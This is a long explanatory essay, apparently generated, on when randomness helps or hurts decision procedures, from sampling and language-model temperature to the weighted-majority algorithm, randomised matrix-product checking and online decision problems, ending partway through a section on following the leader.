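# Noisy decision procedures in AI systems: what randomness saves and what it costs in reliability

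## What a noisy decision procedure is

A noisy decision procedure is a way of reaching a decision in which chance settles some of the steps, so that two runs on the same input can end differently. People use such procedures mainly because they are cheap. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of 10 million customer records contain a mistake. Reading every record gives the exact answer. Reading 10,000 records drawn at random gives an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, for a thousandth of the work. (The standard error is the typical gap between estimate and truth over many repetitions of the draw.)

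The figure comes from a short calculation. If the true share is p, a single random record has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent draws divides that variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the error is at most √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005. This doesn't depend on the size of the database, provided the sample is a small part of it, so 10,000 records would also be enough for a database of 10 billion. The error falls only as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many records, 40,000 here, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a million.

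The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that if a model solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between two models' scores mean little.

Sampling works much less well for finding rare things. If one record in 100,000 is fraudulent, about 90% of samples of 10,000 records will contain no fraud. Such a sample still gives an estimate very close to the true share, but it is useless for finding the fraud.

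### Procedures that gamble with the answer and procedures that gamble with time

Computer scientists call a procedure randomised when its steps depend partly on random draws. The analyst's sample is a Monte Carlo procedure, meaning the amount of work is fixed in advance and the answer has a small probability of being wrong (here, further from the truth than the analyst can tolerate). A Las Vegas procedure is always right, but its running time varies.

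*Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing* (Babai, 1979) introduced the name "Las Vegas" for random procedures whose answers can be checked. Babai's version, unlike the modern one, may give up and return a question mark, with probability below one half, but it never returns a wrong answer. Rerunning it until an answer appears gives a Las Vegas procedure in the modern sense, and takes fewer than two attempts on average.

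Randomness can affect a procedure's answer or only its running time, as two problems about whole numbers show. To test whether a number is prime, a standard method picks a random smaller number and uses it to check a condition that every prime satisfies. Brent (1994) explains in *Uses of Randomness in Computation* that a failed check proves the number is not prime, while a composite number passes with probability below one quarter. Ten independent checks bring that probability below one in a million, but passing them all does not prove that the number is prime. In the search for a factor of a large number, randomness affects only the running time, because one division confirms any factor that turns up. Brent describes a method that tries randomly chosen algebraic structures until one yields a factor. Its running time roughly follows an exponential distribution, so about one run in twenty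 takes more than three times the average.

Guarantees also differ in what they average over. Worst-case performance is performance on the hardest input, and average-case performance is the average over an assumed distribution of inputs. Suppose the analyst skips the random draw and reads the first 10,000 records. If the records are in no particular order, this works as well as a random sample. If they are sorted by date and most mistakes entered the database last year, the estimate could be badly off, and repeating the procedure will give the same error. Drawing at random gives the same standard error however the records are arranged, even if someone arranged them to mislead. Brent distinguishes average-case analysis, which assumes the input is random, from a randomised procedure, which generates its own randomness.

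### Bias and variance

Reading the first 10,000 records gives the same answer on every run, but that answer may be wrong. Statisticians separate consistency from accuracy by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the answers from many runs. Variance is the mean squared distance of individual answers from that average.

Write X for the result of one run, μ for the average over many runs and θ for the truth. The error of one run is X − θ = (X − μ) + (μ − θ). Squaring this and averaging over runs gives three terms, and the cross term, 2(μ − θ) times the average of X − μ, is zero because X − μ averages to zero. What remains is:

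mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the analyst samples at random from an outdated copy of the database, in which the share of mistakes is 2 points too low. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the mean squared error is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. Reading the whole outdated copy takes a thousand times the work but only reduces the mean squared error to 4, because nearly all of the error was bias.

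A procedure with no randomness has zero variance, so all of its error is bias. Making a system deterministic therefore does not by itself make it more accurate. It can make the system less accurate if the fixed rule that replaces the random one works badly on the given inputs.

### How a language model picks its next token

In today's AI systems the most familiar random step is the choice of words. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then:

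probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The same formula describes softmax choice in general, in which an agent chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Economists call this the multinomial logit model.

The temperature T sets how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. A token that scores d higher than another is exp(d / T) times as likely to be chosen, so a low temperature magnifies small differences in score and a high one shrinks them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system chooses among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, each action counts as a single token. The table shows the actions' probabilities and, in the last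 column, the chance that two independent runs choose the same action, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

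As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches one. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead pick the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Users have less control over the temperature setting than they used to. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised developers to leave it at 1.0, because lower values could make the model loop or reason worse. Google ignores the setting starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists the same change for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

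A different token matters more when the model acts on it. A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop to plan, call tools such as a database search, read the results and decide what to do next. An unlucky draw in a chat may change only the phrasing, but in an agent it can send a customer to a human supervisor when another run would have looked up the order, and everything after that point differs too. If an agent faced ten choices at temperature 1, each as open as the one in the table, two runs would match on all ten about once in 2,000 pairs. This figure illustrates how differences compound and is not an estimate for any actual system, because in real choices one option is often far more likely than the others, and different paths can lead to the same result.

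Developers often run a model several times and combine the results. In best-of-n, they draw n outputs and keep the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. In a majority vote, they take the most frequent answer.

### Four sources of variation

When an agent behaves differently from one day to the next, the cause may be any of four things, and fixing one does not fix the others. People tend to blame "randomness" for all such differences.

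One source of noise is deliberate randomness, such as the random draw of each token. This kind is the easiest to reproduce because computers seldom use true chance. They usually use a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled output is identical every time if the model, input text, decoding settings, seed and numerical conditions are the same.

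Error from sampling is something else, and it appears even when the agent has no randomness in it at all. Wang asks the reader to imagine two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no variation between runs. The second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions of the same kind would typically move either score by about five. The spread here comes from the choice of questions. Wang separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

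total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 50 percent, and so, on average, does an agent that has an even chance on every task. Both have a total variance of 0.25. Rerunning the same tasks does not change the first agent's score, because all of its variance lies between tasks, but averaging 100 runs per task cuts the second agent's standard error to a tenth of its single-run value, because all of its variance lies within tasks. Users cannot distinguish the two agents from a single run of the test, though they would have very different reasons to worry about each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to average success rates partly for this reason.

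Rounding and hardware can also change a model's output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This shifts the scores very slightly, which can change the top token when two are nearly tied. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The researchers could make all 1,000 texts identical, but the model ran more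 slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and version of the graphics chips.

Finally, the environment changes. A web page has new text, a customer's order has shipped since yesterday, or a tool times out. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent these changes, or changes to the model itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud companies may replace a model with a newer version under the same name without telling anyone.

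From here on, noise means variation in an agent's output that its input does not explain, whether someone added it on purpose or left it in because removing it has drawbacks. An agent that acts differently after reading a changed database is responding to its input, and it would be worse if it ignored the change. Whether variation is noise therefore depends on what counts as the input. The batch effect is a borderline case because it is noise to a user who sees only their own request, while an engineer who sees every request on the server can treat the output as a fixed function of the traffic.

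### The question in dispute

The analyst could easily accept an error of half a percentage point in exchange for doing a thousandth of the work, because a small error on that question does little harm. The tradeoff is harder to judge when the procedure chooses actions. Every run saves work, but the harm may come in one run in a thousand and fall on a person who had no say in taking the risk. The dispute is therefore partly about when the savings justify the variance. That depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, whether anyone can check an answer before acting on it, and how much work a deterministic alternative would take.

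Researchers also disagree about whether variance threatens predictable behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues borrow their standard from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variance as a liability even when a system's average performance is acceptable. They measure an agent's consistency, meaning whether it behaves the same way under identical conditions, separately from its robustness when conditions change. *Stochastic CHAOS* takes the opposite position, with the subtitle "Why Deterministic Inference Kills".

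Noisy decisions can also make it hard to judge value stability, which is whether an agent keeps the same aims across runs, contexts and time. A support agent that looks up the order on one run and asks for clarification on the next may be pursuing the same aim in different ways. But if it grants a refund on one run and refuses the same refund on the next, an observer cannot tell from those two actions alone whether it misjudged the case once or had different aims.

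## The case that a good reasoner never needs randomness

The strictest view of noise comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, which holds that an agent gains nothing by tossing a coin if it knows what it wants and how likely it thinks each possibility is. In the standard (Bayesian) version of the theory, a prior gives the probability the agent assigns to each possible state of the world, and utilities measure how good each outcome would be. The agent takes the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

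### Why a mixture cannot beat its best part

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, considers a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction and would like to drive straight through. He assumes a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, a loss of 20 units from a fine, and a loss of 1.1 units in time, fuel and brake wear from stopping. The average loss from driving through is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so the driver should stop. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives an average loss of 1.55, halfway between the two options. If the driver goes through with probability q, the average loss is 1.1 + 0.9q, which is lowest when q is zero. The options tie only if the chance of a patrol is exactly 5.5%, in which case tossing a coin gives the same average loss as either option.

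The general proof takes one line. Suppose the agent picks option a with probability δ(a), state s has probability p(s), and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. The value of the mixed choice δ is:

V(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) [ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s) ] = Σₐ δ(a) V(a)

The expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the deterministic options it mixes, and an average is never higher than the highest number in it. So at least one of those options does at least as well as the mixture. This is often called the convexity argument, because a function is convex if its value at a mixture is no higher than the average of its values at the parts.

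The argument also applies to computer programs. Once a randomised program has drawn its random bits, the rest of the run is deterministic, so the program is a mixture of deterministic programs, one for each possible string of bits. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, at least one of those strings does at least as well as the average. The proof doesn't show how to find that string, though, and the search could take more work than the randomness saved.

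The middle step of the proof, which swaps the order of the sums, works only if p(s) doesn't depend on what the agent does. If an opponent can see how the agent mixes its choices and respond, p(s) changes with the mixture and the value is no longer a simple average. Randomising is sensible in rock-paper-scissors against such an opponent.

Experiments are a harder test for the argument, because scientists regard random assignment as the gold standard. Icard imagines a trial with four participants. The experimenter is certain that only one trait besides the treatment could affect the outcome, and that two of the four have it. The experimenter should put one of those two in each group. Drawing two equal groups at random would put both in the same group a third of the time, and the trial could not then separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the trait.

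### Noise as a sign of a fault

The physicist Jaynes (1995) titled one section of *Probability Theory* "The Folly of Randomization". He treated probability as a logic for reasoning from incomplete information, without reference to chance. A coin toss adds nothing to what a reasoner knows about the question, and a reasoner who follows it may be ignoring something useful. Icard quotes Jaynes's best-known remark on the subject, that for every randomised way of doing something there is a non-randomised way that gets better results from the same data "but requires more thinking". This is a stronger claim than the convexity argument, which proves only that some deterministic option is at least as good.

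Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety and rationality, took the same side in two 2008 posts, "Worse Than Random" and "The Weighted Majority Algorithm". "Worse Than Random" argues that if adding noise makes a system work better, some step of the original system was doing worse than chance, and that anyone who works out why can usually build something better than the noisy version.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a lock with a four-step combination and 20 numbers at each step, which makes 160,000 combinations. A foolish lockpicker tries 0-0-0-0 over and over. Trying combinations at random is much better and takes 160,000 attempts on average, but the improvement comes from knowing that the combination stays the same, so a failed attempt isn't worth repeating. A lockpicker who fully uses that knowledge tries the combinations in order. This takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more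 than 160,000, whereas the random lockpicker still has a 37% chance of not having opened the lock after 160,000 attempts.

Noise can also hide a fault by partly cancelling it. Yudkowsky imagines a small neural network that estimates the share of blue cards in a pack. The true share is 70%, but the network estimates 90% because each card it sees changes its settings too much. Its programmer mixes in random cards, half of them blue, and adjusts how many until its estimate falls to 70%. If the real cards come in a pattern, say seven blue and then three red, the added cards make that pattern harder to learn. Reducing the size of each change would have fixed the error without this loss.

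Yudkowsky accepts that, in practice, programmers can sensibly use a simple pseudo-random procedure when applying all the available knowledge would take more effort than it is worth. He credits the procedure's success to the predictable failings of the deterministic alternatives.

This position has some practical support. Wolfram Science's *Randomized algorithms* notes that deterministic methods have often replaced randomised ones with no loss of efficiency. One example is Monte Carlo integration, which estimates the average of a function from its values at random points. The points need to cover the range evenly, and a calculated sequence usually covers it more evenly than random draws.

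### The weighted-majority algorithm

Computer scientists have nevertheless proved that some randomised procedures have better guarantees than their deterministic versions. Yudkowsky's second post takes on one of these proofs. The weighted-majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced, combines the advice of several experts of unknown quality. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, the survey that Yudkowsky works from, explains it with weather forecasts. Every day n experts predict whether it will rain, the algorithm makes its own prediction from theirs, and then it finds out whether it rained. The deterministic version works like this:

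1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer and predict the answer with the larger total.
3. After seeing the weather, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong, and return to step 2.

Blum makes no assumptions about the experts, who may all be useless or may all copy each other. The aim is therefore only to do nearly as well as the best of them. Let m be the number of mistakes the best expert makes, M the number the algorithm makes, and W the total weight, which starts at n. When the algorithm is wrong, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the halving removes at least a quarter of W. After M mistakes, W is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. The best expert still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total, so:

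(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ

Taking logarithms gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

The randomised version changes only step 2. It predicts each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the weight, so if experts with three quarters of the weight expect rain, it predicts rain with probability 75%. Let Fᵢ be the share of the weight behind the wrong answer on day i. This is also the probability that the algorithm is wrong that day, so its expected number of mistakes is the sum of all the Fᵢ. The halving multiplies W by 1 − Fᵢ/2 each day, and the final weight is again at least (1/2)ᵐ. Since ln(1 − x) is never more than −x, taking logarithms gives:

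expected M = Σ Fᵢ ≤ 2(m ln 2 + ln n) ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n

Blum then replaces the halving with a milder penalty, which brings the multiplier of m closer to 1 but increases the second term. The table shows the bounds for 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes.

| Version | Penalty for a wrong expert | Bound | Mistakes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | weight × 1/2 | 2.41(m + log₂ n) | 250 |
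| Randomised | weight × 1/2 | 1.39m + 2 ln n | 144 on average |
| Randomised | weight × 3/4 | 1.15m + 4 ln n | 126 on average |

Yudkowsky found this result suspicious. The two halving versions receive the same information and update the weights in the same way, so the randomised one can't learn more. Randomising also seems to be an elementary error. Someone who bets on cards that are 70% blue wins 70% of the time by always betting on blue, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) by betting on blue with probability 70%.

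### An adversary who cannot see the random bits

Blum explains the improvement by saying that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The deterministic version does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer. It is then certain to be wrong, and it learns as little as it can from the mistake because only a quarter of the weight disappears. The randomised version loses the same weight in this case but has nearly an even chance of being right.

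The deterministic algorithm reaches its bound exactly only if every mistake comes on a day like that and all the experts are right on every other day, so that it learns nothing from those days. Yudkowsky observes that only an adversary who could predict the algorithm in detail would arrange the weather this way. The randomised bound holds against an adversary who knows everything about the algorithm except its random bits. If the adversary gets a copy of those bits, the bound fails, even though the algorithm makes the same predictions as before. Yudkowsky concludes that the advantage comes from limiting what the adversary knows, and that in ordinary conditions the deterministic version should make fewer mistakes, provided some of the experts are better than chance.

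A reader tested this with a few simulations and reported the results in the comments on the post. When the experts' errors were independent, the randomised version did worse on average, and both versions did far better than their bounds. The bounds can be too loose to be useful. A commenter on a later repost, *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, took one expert who is right 59% of the time and another who always says the opposite. Over 100 days, the deterministic bound is 101 mistakes and the randomised bound is 58, both worse than tossing a coin.

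Yudkowsky also objected that a smaller upper bound does not prove an algorithm is better, since someone might later find a tighter proof for the other one. This objection has not held up as well. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) worked out the best guarantees any algorithm could have. They found that the best randomised learner makes about half as many mistakes in the worst case as the best deterministic one, so a tighter proof cannot close the gap. They assume that the adversary sees the probability of each prediction but not the random draw.

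Halving the error rate can make a useless forecaster useful. Filmus and colleagues compare a randomised learner that is wrong 25% of the time with a deterministic one that is wrong 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. *Randomized Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a set of course notes, gives a simpler case with two experts, one who always says yes and one who always says no. An adversary who can predict a deterministic algorithm makes it wrong every day. One of the two experts must still be right at least half the time, and an algorithm that flips a coin is right half the time on average.

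### When nobody knows the distribution

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Yudkowsky in the same comments. He fully accepted the convexity argument for average-case performance but rejected it for the worst case, because on some problems a random search provably needs to examine far fewer items than any deterministic search does on its hardest input. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the mathematics, but he wanted people to say, instead of "worst case," that the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in the agent's mind except the bits marked as random.

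Aaronson agreed that his field works this way, and joked that it is "basically mathematicized paranoia". But he said it does so because the inputs are unknown, and that nobody literally believes the world is hostile. The analyst with the date-sorted database, for example, could get a badly wrong estimate without having an enemy. Yudkowsky replied that once an agent knows its probability distribution, it should work from that and not prepare for the worst. Aaronson wrote, "That's an enormous 'once'", because a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what inputs a program will receive and wants it to work anyway.

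Yudkowsky expected that an environment too orderly to treat as random would probably have order worth exploiting. He said he based this on his theory, not on professional experience. He and Aaronson both favoured removing randomness where possible, though Aaronson thought this was hard and sometimes impossible. Whether it can always be done with a reasonable amount of computation is the open question known as P versus BPP.

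The argument resumed in 2014, when Luke Muehlhauser reprinted the exchange under the title "Can noise have power?" and invited further comment. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied with "The Power of Noise", which accepts the convexity argument but questions whether agents should always reason from a prior. One of his reasons comes from software engineering. Programmers build large systems from reusable components, each with a contract that specifies which inputs it accepts. A programmer can check a single input against an ordinary contract such as "a list of numbers", but can't tell from a single input whether a component is receiving lists from the distribution its designer had in mind. And if one component needs its inputs to follow a distribution, every component that passes data to it has to produce that distribution. A component with a worst-case guarantee avoids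 both problems, and a random step is often the easiest way to get that guarantee.

Steinhardt's other main reason is that researchers often lack a good prior. If researchers testing whether a job-training programme raises earnings choose participants by any rule other than chance, the rule may be linked to something else that affects earnings. Icard's experimenter could do better than chance because there was only one trait to balance, and it was known. Researchers usually run trials because they don't yet understand the subject, and Steinhardt objects that a ban on randomising would require them to act as if they did.

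He also describes a bargain that works only with a lottery. A seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. The buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object, and each side gains $50 on average. This is consistent with the convexity argument, which compares options that a single agent could choose. The seller would prefer to take the $450 and keep the object, but no buyer would agree to that. The buyer and seller can agree on the lottery only before they know its outcome.

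In the comments on Steinhardt's post, Yudkowsky asked for a case with no intelligent opponent in which true randomness would work but a good pseudo-random generator would fail. One commenter replied that no practical cases were known, but that people still have to treat the bits as random to prove anything useful about the program. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how to analyse noisy procedures, since both sides accept that a deterministic generator can supply the bits.

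The convexity argument still holds for an agent that has a prior it trusts, can compare all its options without effort, and faces an environment that isn't affected by how it chooses. Icard thinks agents often fail to meet these conditions, and adds that a shortage of memory can justify randomising even when reasoning takes no effort. An agent that has run out of time should take whatever option looks best then, which may be a random one, even if another hour of thought would have produced a better deterministic choice.

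The extra thinking that Jaynes mentioned can take a lot of computation. Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, discusses methods that estimate an integral by building a statistical model of the function instead of averaging its values at random points. With a Gaussian process, the common kind of model, the number of operations typically grows with the cube of the number of points. For 10,000 points, it is on the order of a trillion, while a plain average needs about 10,000 additions.

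## The case that random choices save computation

Sorting shows how a random step saves work, because we can count every comparison. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item as a pivot and compares every other item with it. It puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, then does the same to each side until nothing is left to split. If the pivots land near the middle, each split roughly halves the pieces and sorting finishes quickly. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each pass removes only one item, and the total is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1, or about n²/2 comparisons, which is 500 billion for a million items.

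The bad case is quite ordinary. A program that always uses the first item as its pivot runs into it whenever someone hands it a list that is already sorted. Picking each pivot at random removes the problem, and a short argument gives the expected cost. Number the items from smallest to largest. Quicksort compares items i and j only if one of the two becomes a pivot before anything between them does, since a pivot from in between would send them to different sides. There are j − i + 1 items from i to j, and each is equally likely to become a pivot first, so the probability of a comparison is 2 / (j − i + 1). Adding this up over all pairs gives:

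expected comparisons = Σ 2 / (j − i + 1) ≈ 2n ln n

For a million items the formula gives about 28 million comparisons (the exact sum is nearer 25 million). The argument doesn't depend on the list's starting order, so the average is the same for a sorted list, a reversed one or one arranged to cause trouble. This is a Las Vegas procedure, and its running time doesn't vary much. The standard deviation is about 0.65n, or 650,000 comparisons, which is less than 3% of the average.

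Yudkowsky could fairly cite this example in support of his own view, though. Merge sort, which uses no randomness, never needs more than 20 million comparisons for a million items. Randomness makes up for a badly chosen pivot rule in quicksort, but it does not reduce the computation that sorting itself requires. Programmers often prefer quicksort anyway because it rearranges the items in place, while merge sort usually needs a second block of memory as large as the list.

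### Checking a matrix product

Deterministic methods have not caught up when the job is to check someone else's multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, so n³ in all. For n = 10,000 that is a trillion. Suppose a user sends matrices A and B to a faster machine and gets back a matrix C that is supposed to equal AB. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without computing AB:

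1. Draw a vector r of n numbers, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A, and separately compute Cr.
3. Reject C if the two answers differ.

A correct product always passes, but a wrong one may pass too. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with 2 × 2 matrices in which the first row of AB − C is (1, −1). The check misses these two errors if r is (1, 1), because they cancel, but finds them if r is (1, 0).

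A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. Each wrong entry is multiplied by one random bit. With the other bits fixed, switching that bit from 0 to 1 changes the result by the size of the error, so at most one of the two settings can give zero.

Each round takes three matrix-vector products, according to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), or 3n² multiply-and-add steps. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million steps. Twenty rounds, each with a new random vector, take 6 billion steps, less than a hundredth of the work of recomputing the product. A wrong product passes all twenty with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or just under one in a million. The check is a Monte Carlo procedure that can accept a wrong product but never rejects a correct one.

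Drawing the entries of r from more than two values makes the check much stronger. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking delegated language-model computations, uses a finite number system in which the chance of missing an error in one round is at most one divided by the number of values in the system. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* uses a system large enough that three rounds bring the chance of accepting a given wrong product below 1 in 2¹⁸². Its procedure also fixes C before drawing r, because a supplier who knew r in advance could choose an error that r misses. The guarantee therefore holds only against someone who cannot see the random bits, as with the randomised weighted-majority algorithm.

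The check saves nothing for multiplying a matrix by a single vector. *Maverick* points out that the multiplication and the check both take on the order of n² steps. If the matrix stays the same, as a trained model's weights do, a verifier could compute the product of r and the matrix once and reuse it, but only while r stays secret.

### Whether faster multiplication could close the gap

The comparison with n³ somewhat overstates the random check's advantage, because the schoolbook method is not the fastest. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose number of operations grows roughly as n^2.81, and later work lowered the exponent to 2.371339. If the exponent had reached 2, recomputing the product would take hardly more work than checking it.

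Proofs released in late 2026 settled this question for arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent for complex numbers is at most 9/4, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gave a version that works in every field (a number system with the four usual operations). In November, OpenAI proved that no arithmetic circuit can have a lower exponent. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the company also wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In this model, recomputing the product therefore can't be as fast as the n² check.

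That left open whether some clever deterministic check could avoid the multiplication altogether. Chen proved that it can't. If a deterministic procedure is right about every possible A, B and C made of real numbers, its cost has the same exponent as multiplication. This is surprising at first, since a checker only has to answer yes or no. The proof gets a multiplication out of the checker by changing both matrices slightly:

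(A + tU)(B + sV) = AB + tUB + sAV + tsUV

The last term contains the product of U and V, which can be any two matrices. Over some range of inputs, the checker goes through the same steps for every correct C, and the equalities it tests along the way must determine C completely, or it would accept a wrong answer. Chen uses those equalities to work out how C responds when A and B change together, which gives UV. A checker with s steps therefore leads to a formula for matrix multiplication with at most 30s products, or to formulas of that size that approximate it arbitrarily closely, which is enough to fix the exponent. The argument doesn't apply to Freivalds's check, which tests only n equalities for any one vector. These are far too few to determine n² entries, but the check is allowed to be wrong for some vectors.

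So a randomised procedure provably beats every deterministic one on this problem, by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^0.25. Chen cites a 1992 result that showed a gap for a different problem, but only by a logarithmic factor.

The theorem is about growth, however, and guarantees little at practical sizes. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a page from a blog on computational complexity, gives the lower bound as n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 this is 500 million, which is less than twenty rounds of the random check take. The random check saves computation in practice at that size because the methods people use to multiply matrices take far more operations than the bound. According to the blog, nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits as actual computers do.

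### Searching where most places will do

Freivalds's check is close to a more general test. Chen rewrites the question of whether AB = C as whether the polynomial xᵀ(AB − C)y, whose variables are the entries of x and y, is zero everywhere. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to any such question. By the lemma, if a polynomial of degree d is not zero everywhere and we draw each variable's value at random from a set of N numbers, the probability that the polynomial equals zero is at most d/N.

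With one variable, the bound holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. When another variable x is added, let xᵏ be the highest power of x that appears and q the polynomial that multiplies it. Since q has degree at most d − k, random values of the other variables make it zero with probability at most (d − k)/N. If q isn't zero, substituting those values leaves a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and a random x is one of its roots with probability at most k/N. The two bounds add up to d/N.

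The saving can be enormous because a short formula may expand into a very long polynomial. Multiplying out (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₅₀ + y₅₀) gives 2⁵⁰ terms, about a million billion, but evaluating it at one point takes only 50 additions and 49 multiplications. To test whether two such formulas are equivalent, a program can evaluate both at one random point and compare the results. If it draws the values from the first billion whole numbers, the chance that it mistakes different formulas for equal ones is at most 1 in 20 million. A deterministic program could instead multiply everything out. If no variable is squared in either formula, it could also detect any difference by trying every combination of 0 and 1 for the 100 variables, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

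Nearly every point therefore reveals the difference, and the only difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which points don't. Random testing fails where revealing points are rare, just as a random sample of records fails to find rare fraud. The complexity blog gives the example of deciding whether a formula made of one layer of ORs under one layer of ANDs can ever be true. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve tens of thousands of other problems that nobody can solve quickly. Such a formula may be true for only one combination of its variables' values, which a random guess will almost never hit.

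A search through a string of bits shows the same thing without any algebra. Suppose exactly half of the n bits are 1s and a program has to find one of them, as when it needs a free block on a disk with a million blocks, half of them in use. If it reads the blocks in a fixed order, it may reach all the used ones first and need n/2 + 1 reads, or 500,001. This happens when the disk fills up from the beginning and the program also reads from the beginning. Changing the order during the search doesn't help, because every read returns the same result until the program finds a free block. Every deterministic search therefore has some arrangement of blocks that makes it this slow.

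A program that reads blocks at random has an even chance of success each time. However the blocks are arranged, it needs two reads on average and takes more than 20 in fewer than one run in a million. If it avoids rereading blocks, it could still read all 500,000 used blocks first, so in one sense its worst case is no better. But the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and rearranging the disk can't increase it. Aaronson had this kind of problem in mind when he defended random search against Yudkowsky.

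### Following a perturbed leader

In these examples, the randomness affects only the calculation, and the user still gets a sorted list or a free block. An agent that makes repeated decisions can also benefit from randomness, but its actions then become noisy. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) considers an agent that chooses one of several options in each period and then learns the loss each option would have produced. The agent aims for a total loss close to that of the single option that was best in hindsight.

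The obvious policy is to follow the leader, which means choosing whichever option has the lowest total cost so far. Kalai and Vempala give a sequence of costs that defeats it:

| Period | Totals so far (A, B) | Leader | Cost of A | Cost of B | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
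| 5 | 2, 1.5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent always switches one period too late. After 1,000 periods its total loss is about 1,000, whereas staying with either option would have kept it to about 500. Losses can alternate like this without an opponent, for example on two roads where most drivers switch to whichever was quicker yesterday. As with the forecasting experts, an opponent who can predict a deterministic policy can make it incur a loss of 1 in every period, while the best of n options incurs at most 1/n of that total.

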